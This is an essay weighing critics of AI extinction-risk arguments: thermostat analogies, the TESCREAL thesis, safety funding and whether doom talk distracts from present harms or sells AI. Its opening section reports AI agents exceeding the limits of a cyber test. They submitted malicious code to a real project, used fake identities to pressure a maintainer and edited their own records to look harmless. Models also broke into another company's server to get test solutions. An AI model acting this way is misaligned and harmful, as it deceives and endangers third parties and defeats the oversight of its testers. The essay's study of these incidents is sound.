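Seymour argues that a language model, however well it performs its tasks, has no more internal goals than a thermostat or a motion detector. He describes it as a fixed function that a computer runs repeatedly, with no inner life or continuous existence. Researchers may find it convenient to say that a model wants something, as people might say a thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees. In Seymour's view, existential-risk theorists illegitimately treat this convenient description as a real cause, one that could lead the model to protect itself, gather resources and hide its intentions.

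He is right that a description is not a cause, and that nobody should infer a survival instinct from a figure of speech. But the thermostat setting in his comparison does cause the boiler to come on, without any inner life. The argument from loss of control requires a system that keeps working towards a result and finds its own means. A model's weights may stay fixed while it works, but the software around it stores what it has done and feeds that back in, so an agent can pursue one task over thousands of steps. Researchers can observe whether it then chooses means that people would forbid.

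In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, observed AI agents acting against real people or organisations, beyond the limits of a test. The test required seven models to break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI ran it 122 times with internet access and with the developers' filters against cyberattacks switched off. Agents went beyond the limits in this way in ten runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs that used Mythos 5, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. The tenth involved an OpenAI model.

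In the worst incident, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real, volunteer-run open-source project. It looked up the maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the submission, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. An agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. AISI staff learned of the incident only when security monitoring picked up traffic through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from.

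Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone, and AISI concluded that deception emerged as a by-product of pursuing the task. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task look impossible within its limits, but the model also exceeded those limits in runs where it had what it needed to succeed properly.

Seymour's answer appears in *The extinction pitch* (2026), a reprint of his essay, where he discusses another case. In July, OpenAI's models were taking a test of hacking skills when they worked out that a server at Hugging Face, another AI company, held the solutions, and they broke into it. "Nothing went rogue", he writes, because the models did what they were instructed to do. The programmer Simon Willison similarly found the AISI attacks "entirely unsurprising", given the open internet and the missing filters. This is a fair criticism of the testers, and AISI has accepted much of it. But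 OpenAI had asked for solutions, not for a break-in at another company. Theorists of existential risk also expect capable systems to take harmful shortcuts to the goals people set them, so the predictability of these shortcuts is hardly evidence against their view.

The model may have treated the exercise as a game. In October, AISI (2026) published a second account, which examines the attack as a failure of alignment. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran simulated versions of the exercise for the technical report behind it, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 often concluded on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. Anthropic found the same pattern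 in related incidents and called one part of it "recklessness", a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task.

This is good evidence against the thermostat comparison, because a thermostat doesn't invent a person to help it reach its target. It is much weaker evidence for the rest of the extinction argument. The agents didn't try to break out of the secure environment or attack AISI's own systems, and the incident revealed no aim beyond finishing the exercise. AISI also cannot say how often such behaviour would occur outside a test. Someone who had put the chance of extinction at one in a million because they thought models can't pursue goals should now raise the estimate, but the incident doesn't show by how much.

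### Which harms depend on AI working

Critics sometimes argue in one chapter that AI is useless and in the next that it gives its owners frightening power. These claims can be consistent if they concern different systems or tasks. But better AI would affect the harms from useless systems and the harms from powerful ones differently, so critics would do well to separate them.

| What the harm needs | Examples | Effect of better AI |
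|---|---|---|
| AI that fails | Wrongful arrests after false face matches; hospitals that trust an unreliable tool | The harm shrinks if users and uses stay the same |
| AI that works | Facial recognition that prevents protests; software that replaces workers who could have gone on strike | The harm grows |
| Neither | Low pay for data workers; lobbying by data-centre companies; harsh penalties for people a model selects | Little changes |

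Marcetic's complaint about war and health care belongs mostly in the first row. He argues that exaggerated claims have encouraged people to use AI where it isn't ready, and that people unfamiliar with it accept its mistakes. More accurate tools would reduce this harm but not eliminate it. When fraud is rare, for example, even a good model flags many honest people. Officials may also use a tool on far more people because it is more accurate, which could leave as many victims as before.

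The critics' best causal evidence is in the second row. The estimated fall in unrest in China came from cameras and software that did what police bought them to do. The customer-support assistant could teach novices the best agents' habits only because it worked. Lavender belongs in two rows, because the Israeli officers described a system that was wrong about a tenth of the people it marked and fast enough to supply thousands of names. A system that can carry out a long task without help is useful to a police force, but the same ability makes it dangerous if nobody can stop it. A critic who accepts the mathematical and software results of 2026 should therefore worry more about surveillance and labour, and has less reason than before to dismiss loss of control.

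Several arguments against the companies don't depend on how capable AI is or will become. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, rejects the extinction story but wants governments to intervene because people who believe it run the leading laboratories. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* asks why private companies should have such power over the future, whether or not AI will kill everyone. Garrison Lovely, in Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), thinks AI does pose existential risks and also wants to confront the industry's concentrated power.

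The Dutch repayment rule for childcare benefits belongs in the third row, since even a perfect model would have left it in place.

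## What critics say about the origins of extinction fears

Some critics who dispute how likely extinction is also ask how so many people in AI came to take it seriously, and whose money helped. In the best-known answer, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argue that the wish to build general AI and the fear of it grew out of the same beliefs, and that these beliefs descend from eugenics, the attempt to improve the human species by controlling who has children.

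"The TESCREAL bundle" appeared in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power* (2024), a special issue of the online journal First Monday. The issue's editors, Burrell and Metcalf (2024), argue in *Introduction for the special issue* that the "power, wealth, and ideology of a small cohort of industrialists" seems to limit what computer scientists can publish. Several of the papers had struggled to find a publisher. Metcalf said in an interview with Hendrix (2024), *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that earlier reviewers had often found such work too negative or too sweeping. The editors took this as pressure to go easy on the field, and had the contributors review one another's papers. But opponents of the TESCREAL paper object most to its sweeping claims about groups of people, which friendly reviewers are less likely to catch.

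### Seven ideologies in one acronym

Torres spent about ten years in the movement they now criticise, and much of their work there was on AI safety. Their acronym lists seven ideologies in roughly the order they appeared.

| Ideology | Central idea | Associated people |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing | Julian Huxley, Nick Bostrom |
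| Extropianism | An early transhumanist movement of the late 1980s, committed to perpetual progress and self-transformation | Max More |
| Singularitarianism | Technical progress will soon outrun human understanding, perhaps through self-improving AI | Ray Kurzweil |
| Cosmism (modern) | Humans will merge with machines, upload their minds and spread through space | Ben Goertzel |
| Rationalism | People can learn to reason and decide better; the community grew up around the website LessWrong | Eliezer Yudkowsky |
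| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good | William MacAskill |
| Longtermism | Effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics | MacAskill, Bostrom |

It is unclear how much of this someone has to believe to count as a "TESCREAList". In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (2023), Torres first uses the word for people who endorse most or all of the bundle, and later for anyone linked to more than one part of it. A programmer who reads LessWrong and gives to malaria charities on effective altruists' advice fits the looser definition, even if she does not want to live for ever or colonise space.

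According to Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres drew on the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting and histories of eugenics. Such sources can show what prominent people wrote and funded, but not how many AI researchers agree with them. The writer R. U. Sirius, a longtime associate of transhumanism, pressed Torres on whether many people accept the whole bundle (Sirius, in *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*), which only a survey could establish.

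### From eugenics to general AI

Gebru and Torres divide eugenics into two waves. The first began with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century. Its supporters encouraged childbearing among people they considered fit and tried to prevent it among others, sometimes by forced sterilisation. The second wave began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it seem possible to improve people within a single generation. Its supporters wanted individuals, rather than the state, to choose these improvements.

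The British biologist Julian Huxley connects the two waves. He popularised the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. The Extropians later took up transhumanism, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky met other enthusiasts on the Extropian mailing list. Goertzel, a former Extropian, popularised the term "artificial general intelligence". Gebru and Torres see the ambition to build a superintelligent machine as a continuation of the eugenicists' hope of creating a superior being.

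Huxley's part in this is well documented, but it proves little about people who took up transhumanist ideas decades later. According to a University of Fribourg essay on his eugenics, he was also a founding member of the World Wildlife Fund, and people don't conclude from this that wildlife conservation is eugenic.

Gebru and Torres have better evidence that some of the old attitudes survived. In a 1990s email to the Extropian list, Bostrom claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people. He apologised in 2023, but Torres objects that he did not withdraw the claim. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom listed as an existential risk the possibility that less intelligent people will have more children. Truthdig repeats a former member's report that leaders of effective altruism tested a scoring system that deducted points from members with an IQ below 120. These are good reasons to distrust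 those leaders' judgement about people, but they do not establish that such attitudes motivate the engineers who build general AI. Torres accepts that many of those engineers reject these ideologies or have barely noticed them.

Gebru and Torres also make an argument that someone could accept while rejecting the paper's genealogy. They say that engineers cannot properly test a system that has no defined purpose. A protein-folding program has a defined purpose, but nobody can list everything people will ask of a general assistant. Testers can still check for particular dangers, such as whether the system will break into computers, but passing those tests is little evidence of safety in uses nobody thought of. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) also oppose making general AI the field's goal, and they base their case on what research needs rather than on links to eugenics.

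### Introductions and investments

Links through people and money are much easier to establish. Siméon Campos and Schiff trace many of them in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*. Campos runs an AI safety organisation, so the account is partly an insider's. Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000, under another name, to speed up the arrival of general AI. Its staff came to think that general AI might kill everyone, and in 2005 MIRI began working on how to prevent that. Yudkowsky later introduced DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, to MIRI's main donor, Peter Thiel, who became DeepMind's first investor.

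Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype, invested early in DeepMind and co-founded two organisations that study existential risk. In 2021 he led Anthropic's first large funding round. Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and effective altruist whom an American court later convicted of fraud, led the next one.

Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Campos and Schiff report that people in the field still argue about the grant. Some think it sped up dangerous research. Others reply that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have given the foundation some influence over OpenAI's attention to safety.

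People who feared general AI therefore helped finance companies trying to build it. Torres goes further in the interview with Hendrix, saying that general AI would almost certainly not be a topic today if these ideologies had never existed. That is doubtful, because the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name, already aimed at machines with the full range of human abilities. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that increasingly capable machines might come to dominate people, as Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* recounts. Both came decades before the Extropians. A hedge fund financed China's DeepSeek, which also says it wants to build general AI.

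The bundle probably explains the timing better than it explains the idea itself. In 2010 DeepMind had no product and few academics would admit to working on general AI, so it mattered that a handful of rich people already believed in it. By 2026 the largest technology companies had customers, revenue and rivals, which would give them reason to keep going even if every transhumanist left.

### A community that trains its own experts

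In 2022, Shazeda Ahmed, then a researcher at Princeton, began studying how the small AI safety community had gained so much influence. Bankman-Fried's charity, the FTX Future Fund, was giving it large sums at the time. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, published in the same special issue, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) examined four of the community's activities: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that these activities have joined several overlapping groups into one "epistemic community", meaning people who share values and ways of producing knowledge.

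They illustrate this with an imaginary computer-science student. She joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and finds forums about how to do the most good. These persuade her to work on AI risk, so she takes a job building language models and spends her evenings reading safety papers on the same forums. She never needs to believe everything the community believes. Ahmed told Hendrix that she kept meeting people in effective-altruism clothing who liked the community but didn't agree with all its ideas.

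Some recipients of the money were even less involved. The Future Fund paid for computer-science professors to skip a semester's teaching and do research, and the professors saw the money as just another grant. The fund closed when Bankman-Fried's company went bankrupt in November 2022, but the community kept growing.

Donors had openly planned this kind of growth. Muehlhauser (2017), writing for Open Philanthropy, studied how earlier philanthropists had built young fields such as bioethics and the conservative legal movement. He found that the obvious methods, including fellowships, workshops and new research centres, often work. The foundation, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, has since funded several training programmes. In *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025*, it credits them with producing some of the best technical researchers in AI safety. Applications to one of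 them, MATS, have risen roughly twentyfold, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*.

Cancer researchers also have fellowships, prizes and donors, so these alone can't show that a field's beliefs are wrong. AI safety differs from most fields in that it has had fewer donors and has published more of its work outside universities. Campos and Schiff point out that its forums lack formal peer review and that it often had to fund people before any university offered a relevant qualification. These are reasons to expect shared mistakes, though they don't identify any. To find out whether the field is more insular than others, researchers would have to compare them, and Ahmed and colleagues chose to study only one community. They could have asked similar questions about its critics. DAIR, Gebru's institute, started with $3.7 million from a few large foundations, including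 Ford and MacArthur.

Ahmed also complains that the community hides its connections. She and her colleagues saw forum users advise one another not to mention effective altruism. But when Open Philanthropy announced its grant to OpenAI, it disclosed that its director, Holden Karnofsky, lived with Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, and was engaged to Amodei's sister. The forecasting group Epoch, however, did not reveal until December 2024 that OpenAI had paid for its mathematics benchmark, and some of the mathematicians who wrote problems for it had not known about the funding.

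### Who pays for safety research

According to Campos and Schiff, Open Philanthropy had given about $330 million to work on extreme AI risks by 2023, more than any other donor. In February 2025 it offered roughly $40 million more for technical research in a single funding call. Open Philanthropy's *Epoch AI Worldview Investigations* lists two general grants to Epoch totaling about $8.9 million. For comparison, the five largest American spenders on AI infrastructure planned to spend $330 million every three and a half hours in 2026.

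AI companies now fund much of the field, but their grants to outsiders are small. In 2023, four of them and several philanthropists set up a safety fund of just over $10 million, and in 2026 OpenAI gave $7.5 million to an alignment programme run by Britain's AI Security Institute. The companies probably spend far more on their own safety teams, but they don't publish those budgets, so outsiders can't reliably estimate the total. Their promises are a poor guide to what they provide. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of superintelligent AI. It disbanded the team within a year, and *Fortune* reported that the team had never received its share.

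Funding for AI safety may also become less independent of AI companies. Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, most of which is in Anthropic shares. If much of it goes to AI safety, researchers who study Anthropic could depend on donors who got rich from the company. Company grants to university professors raise the same worry.

### Replies from inside the bundle

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan objects that the label "TESCREAL" groups together people who want opposite things. Yudkowsky wants an indefinite pause in AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will cause deaths that AI could have prevented. Andreessen put "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile, but many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism, one of the ideologies the label covers.

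Brennan concedes that the label helps outsiders follow the argument, just as a medieval visitor might need the term "liberal democracy" to understand American politics. Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds are not unique and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread among the stars, much as Republicans and Democrats both assume that voters should choose the government. Torres also says that pessimists and enthusiasts share a background. The dispute is therefore largely about whether shared assumptions make people part of one movement. Brennan seems right that they don't, since the visitor couldn't use the term "liberal democracy" to predict how anyone would vote.

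James Hughes, a sociologist on the left of the transhumanist movement, and Eli Sennesh compared the TESCREAL thesis to a conspiracy theory in a 2023 essay. The comparison is unfair to the thesis's account of funding, most of which is on the public record. Their better point, about politics, is that transhumanist ideas also came from socialists such as the scientist J. D. Bernal, whom a history leading from Galton to Silicon Valley tends to leave out.

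People can also fear extinction without being longtermists, as the blogger Scott Alexander, a prominent rationalist, pointed out in 2022. In a 2023 paper, the philosophers Elliott Thornley and Carl Shulman argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, counting only people alive now, would already justify spending much more on preventing catastrophes. Fear of superintelligence is also not limited to transhumanists. In October 2025 the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and an adviser to the Pope on AI all signed a call to prohibit its development for now. However, the call was organised by the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded, so the bundle's critics can still explain how the call came about.

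Torres tells Hendrix that even the most extreme pessimists want general AI as soon as possible and only think people are not ready for it. This claim fits Yudkowsky's long-term hopes, but it fits MIRI's present demand for an off switch much less well, and it doesn't fit people who would be content never to build general AI.

Brennan also argues that the real disagreement is about facts. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone within 30 years will worry about AI, and someone who doesn't will worry more about climate change. This explains most of the dispute over priorities, but not Torres's philosophical objection. Some longtermists count our descendants as part of "humanity" even if they are digital minds. By that definition, machines could peacefully replace every living person without humanity going extinct. Someone who wants people like us to survive would call that a catastrophe. These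 longtermists and their critics could work together to stop an AI from killing everyone and still want very different futures.

### When the origin of a belief is evidence

People can reach a true conclusion for bad reasons or with a wealthy donor's money. Even if Yudkowsky took up AI because he hoped to live for ever, a machine that plans better than people do would be no easier to control. MIRI's early history counts slightly in favour of its warnings, because its staff gave up a project they cared about when they came to believe it was dangerous.

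The origins of a belief can weaken an appeal to expert opinion, but they matter little when the evidence is an experiment that a sceptic can repeat. Suppose a newspaper reports that 60 of 100 researchers at a safety workshop think AI has at least a 10% chance of causing extinction. If a donor paid for the workshop and invited people who were already worried, the figure is weak evidence of what other researchers think. Even without a donor, 60 people who learned the subject from the same book and the same forum have not reached 60 independent judgements.

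Funders can also determine which forecasts get made. Open Philanthropy has tried to counter this by paying for disagreement. In its 2023 essay contest, it asked for arguments that might change its views and received 135 entries, according to Schukraft (2023). It also gave a $75,000 prize to the organisers of a forecasting tournament it had not funded, in which the median forecaster with a strong record put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median specialist put it at 3%. The foundation deserves credit for rewarding a result that could embarrass it. But it still chose the contest's questions, and a union would probably have chosen different ones. The foundation asked how soon AI powerful enough to transform society might arrive and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe.

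Even the name "AI safety" affects who gets money. If the term meant reducing any harm from AI, it would include work on biased welfare scores. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) find this simple definition appealing but in tension with the way many researchers and organisations in the field talk. A fund for "AI safety" can therefore reject work on biased welfare scores without judging its quality.

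Money can also help decide who takes part in policy discussions in Washington. Metcalf told Hendrix that charities linked to effective altruism and longtermism were spending $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress. Janet Haven, who heads Data & Society, a research institute that studies technology's effects on society, attended one of the AI forums Senator Chuck Schumer held in 2023. Schumer asked everyone at the table for their "p(doom)", the existential-risk community's term for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe.

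## Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms and help sell AI

Senator Schumer's guests spent time on p(doom) that they could have spent on welfare scores or warehouse software. Many critics think that, on a much larger scale, talk of extinction draws attention away from the harms AI already does. Many also think it helps sell AI, because a product that might end the world must be powerful enough to be worth a lot of money. Either claim could be true without the other. A warning could raise the price of AI shares without reducing news coverage of wrongful arrests, or it could reduce that coverage and also frighten investors.

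If extinction warnings distract people from present harms, there should be fewer investigations of fraud scores, fewer bills on workplace software or smaller grants for such work than there would have been without the warnings. If the warnings help sell AI, investors or customers should pay more after hearing them than they otherwise would. Both claims are hard to test because it is hard to know what would have happened without the warnings. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 increased fear, investment and reporting on AI's harms all at once, which makes the effect of the warnings difficult to isolate.

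### The reply to the pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021), the paper Timnit Gebru had lost her job at Google over. The paper's title compares language models to parrots, which repeat words without understanding them.

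Gebru and three of her co-authors did not welcome the citation. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the “AI pause” letter* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023) replied that AI's harms "are real and present" and come from the people and companies that deploy it. The four wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have".

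Part of this complaint is about blame rather than attention. Describing the danger as a "powerful digital mind" draws blame away from the company that deployed the software, even in a newspaper that gives extinction risks and present harms equal space.

The complaint that extinction warnings distract from present harms spread quickly. In June 2023 *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply to the editorial, notes that the *Washington Post* ran a similarly dismissive piece a week later. A committee of Britain's House of Lords then called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, though it accepted that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out (*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*). Editors and legislators who give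 this warning have clearly not forgotten present harms, but they may have seen colleagues forget them.

### What five headlines did to readers

The best test of the distraction claim so far is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists in Zurich, registered their predictions in advance and ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain.

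One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

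Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on up to three measures. "Capability" meant how likely AI was to cause an outcome or be able to cause it, "likelihood" meant the chance of it happening within ten years, and "impact" meant how much it would matter if it did. The table gives the difference in ratings between people who read the extinction headlines and the control group. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

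| Rating | Study 1, February 2024 (3,000 Americans) | Study 2, May 2024 (1,500 Americans, 1,500 Britons) | Study 3, June 2024 (4,800 Americans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks: capability (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| Immediate risks: capability (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Immediate risks: likelihood (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate risks: impact (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

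Reading about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing it. It did not make them think AI was less capable of causing immediate harm, and in the first study it made them think AI was more capable of doing so. Participants generally considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

The fall of 0.42 in Study 2 is the only result that supports the critics. People who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests, three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After correction for the number of tests, this result just missed the threshold, with a p-value of 0.051. The larger third study found a small change in the other direction, which could easily be due to chance.

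*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a reply from the existential-risk side, concludes from the experiments that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That goes too far. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's press release, saying that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. The participants came from a paid online panel, and years of headlines might have an effect that five headlines do not. Someone using a rating scale can also give both extinction and job losses nine out of ten, while editors have limited space on the front page and committees have limited time.

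### Newsrooms, legislatures and funders

Suppose a newspaper publishes 20 stories about AI a week, 12 of them on present harms. After a famous resignation, it runs eight stories about extinction. If its reporters still have time for only 20 stories, and they divide the remaining 12 in the same proportions as before, about seven will cover present harms. But if the editor raises the total to 30, 13 could cover present harms. Their share would fall from 60% to 43%, even though the newspaper ran one more story about them than before. A study that measured only shares would report distraction in both cases.

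*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat AI as human, describes the evidence as unsettled because Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

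*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) is more sceptical of the distraction argument and breaks it into steps. Critics claim that extinction talk increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy discussions, lets companies turn those discussions toward the future, and leads politicians to legislate for the future too. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence that extinction talk causes any of this. Executives, for instance in the tobacco and energy industries, influenced policy long before anyone asked them about extinction. Risto Uuk isn't a neutral judge, because he works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, but readers can check the paper's examples.

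In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models, which is the opposite of what the distraction claim predicts. In September 2025 he signed a law on catastrophic risks, and two weeks later he vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss people. Critics could call that distraction, but business groups had lobbied against the workplace bill, and their opposition explains the veto at least as well. Newsom also continued to act on present harms, signing a law on companion chatbots the same month as the veto, partly to protect children.

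Britain offers a better example for the critics. When the government launched its AI Safety Institute in 2023, it included bias and misinformation among the risks the institute would examine. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute, which had limited staff, had dropped a present harm to concentrate on more extreme ones. However, ministers emphasised crime, cyberattacks and weapons, so the change seems to have been driven more by national security than by fear of AI escaping human control.

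By 2023 Open Philanthropy had given almost 90 times as much to work on extreme AI risks as Gebru's institute had started with. But this is evidence that extinction warnings divert money from present harms only if the same donors would otherwise have funded research on bias. Given their roots in effective altruism, they would more likely have paid for malaria nets or pandemic preparation. Funders closer to the critics have also become more generous. In October 2025 ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, promised $500 million over five years for work on making AI serve the public.

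Experts don't seem to have lost interest in present harms either. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts chose the three kinds of risk, out of 24, that most worried them for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%, followed by concentrated power, with 23.5%, and disinformation. The five-year horizon probably favoured nearer dangers.

Until recently, extinction may not have interested the public enough to distract it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that campaigns about existential risk had not produced sustained mobilisation. Public concern rose more when the message was about jobs, relationships or mental health. Ten months later, a single post about extinction reached a far larger audience.

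### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic after about four months. He had previously worked at OpenAI, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger estimated a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade and wrote that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People* quotes the post in full.

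None of this was new, since Geoffrey Hinton had given similar odds for years and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Yet Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported 142 million views on X within about 36 hours, and members of Congress called for new AI rules. On 12 September, Amodei called for stronger safety measures and slower development. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him.

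The companies' finances made people suspicious. Anthropic was weeks away from a planned public share sale that could value it at $2 trillion. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many people took Hubinger's post for either a terrible public relations mistake or calculated "fear marketing".

Natasha Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that, whatever the executives believe, their talk of existential risk is "a highly convenient way to not address" the harms people already know about. She finds the timing suspicious, because the warnings came as people of all political views were turning against data centres and schools were banning AI from classrooms.

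The timing doesn't fit well with a plan to change the subject. The executives chose when to join in, but a junior employee who had just quit started the episode. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) asks why Coxon's warning spread when earlier ones had not, and points out that opposition to data centres had already become a majority view by February and March. Ball wonders whether Coxon's post was a last straw for people already uneasy about what AI was doing to their lives. If so, anger about present harms helped the extinction warning spread, and the warning need not have displaced that anger.

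A poll from 9 September, at the height of the excitement, gives some support to this reading. Blue Rose Research found that 64% of about 2,300 respondents thought advanced AI was likely to endanger humanity one day. Even more, 80%, expected a great many people to lose their jobs within ten years, so concern about extinction had not displaced concern about work. But Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, adds that the firm is aligned with the Democrats and that a think tank has accused its AI polling of using leading questions. The poll also does not show whether any newspaper dropped an investigation that week.

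### Criti-hype

The advertising claim has a name, "criti-hype", which Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined in 2021 for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". Someone who writes criti-hype accepts a company's account of what its product can do but judges the product terrible rather than wonderful. Vinsel included academics who turn the boosters' claims into "risks", and Belshaw quotes him at length in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*.

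Vinsel's complaint was therefore about critics, and it applies to critics of concentrated power as well as to people who fear extinction. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* recalls that the journalist Joseph Bernstein said much the same about alarm over disinformation on social media. He argued that this alarm "supports Facebook's sales pitch", because advertisers would love to buy access to a machine that can change people's minds. Likewise, a campaigner who exaggerates what a mediocre policing tool can detect may help its maker sell it to the police.

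With AI, critics turned the accusation on the companies themselves. When OpenAI's executives spoke of danger in 2023, Brian Merchant wrote in the *Los Angeles Times* that frightening customers doesn't matter to a company selling "fearsome power". Vice's podcast episode *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, based on Vinsel's essay, brought the idea to a wider audience.

Danger might attract money simply because it implies power. Tech Policy Press' *Expanding Hype Literacy to Protect Democracy* reports that many investors urge founders to describe their product as ambitiously as they can. Venture capitalists have a reason to do this, because they expect most of their investments to fail and hope that one will pay for the rest. A 5% chance of owning a company worth $1 trillion is worth $50 billion on average, far more than certain ownership of a company worth $10 billion. For such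 investors, a technology that might transform or destroy the world can be a better bet than one that is merely useful.

A founder can also use the danger to argue that responsible people should build the technology first. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) describes tech "prophets" who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people able to keep humanity safe from it. This argument has raised money, including Musk's for OpenAI and Jaan Tallinn's for Anthropic. But both men already feared AI and wanted their money to make it safer. Raising money from them is different from persuading an investor who doesn't worry about AI, such as a pension fund, that a chatbot is valuable because it is dangerous.

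Neither argument is about selling a product on its safety record. In *How Anthropic's safety first approach won over big business*, Kahn (2025) describes how Anthropic's reputation for caution helped it win corporate customers. A bank that picks a model because it is less likely to leak clients' data is paying for reliability and gains nothing from warnings of extinction.

Richard Seymour and Michael Serazio both argued that Coxon's and Hubinger's warnings serve as advertising. Seymour wrote in Jacobin that people who give these warnings mean that their own work matters more than anything else and needs unprecedented investment. He doesn't doubt their good faith, but he treats Hubinger's post as a statement that Anthropic had approved, whereas Hubinger presented the estimate as what he "personally" thought. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, thinks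 the warnings can be both alarmist and advertising, "intentional or not". He jokes that if AI can wipe out civilisation, it can surely handle some emails. O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us all*, also argues that apocalyptic ideas serve the industry's hunger for capital.

### What investors did

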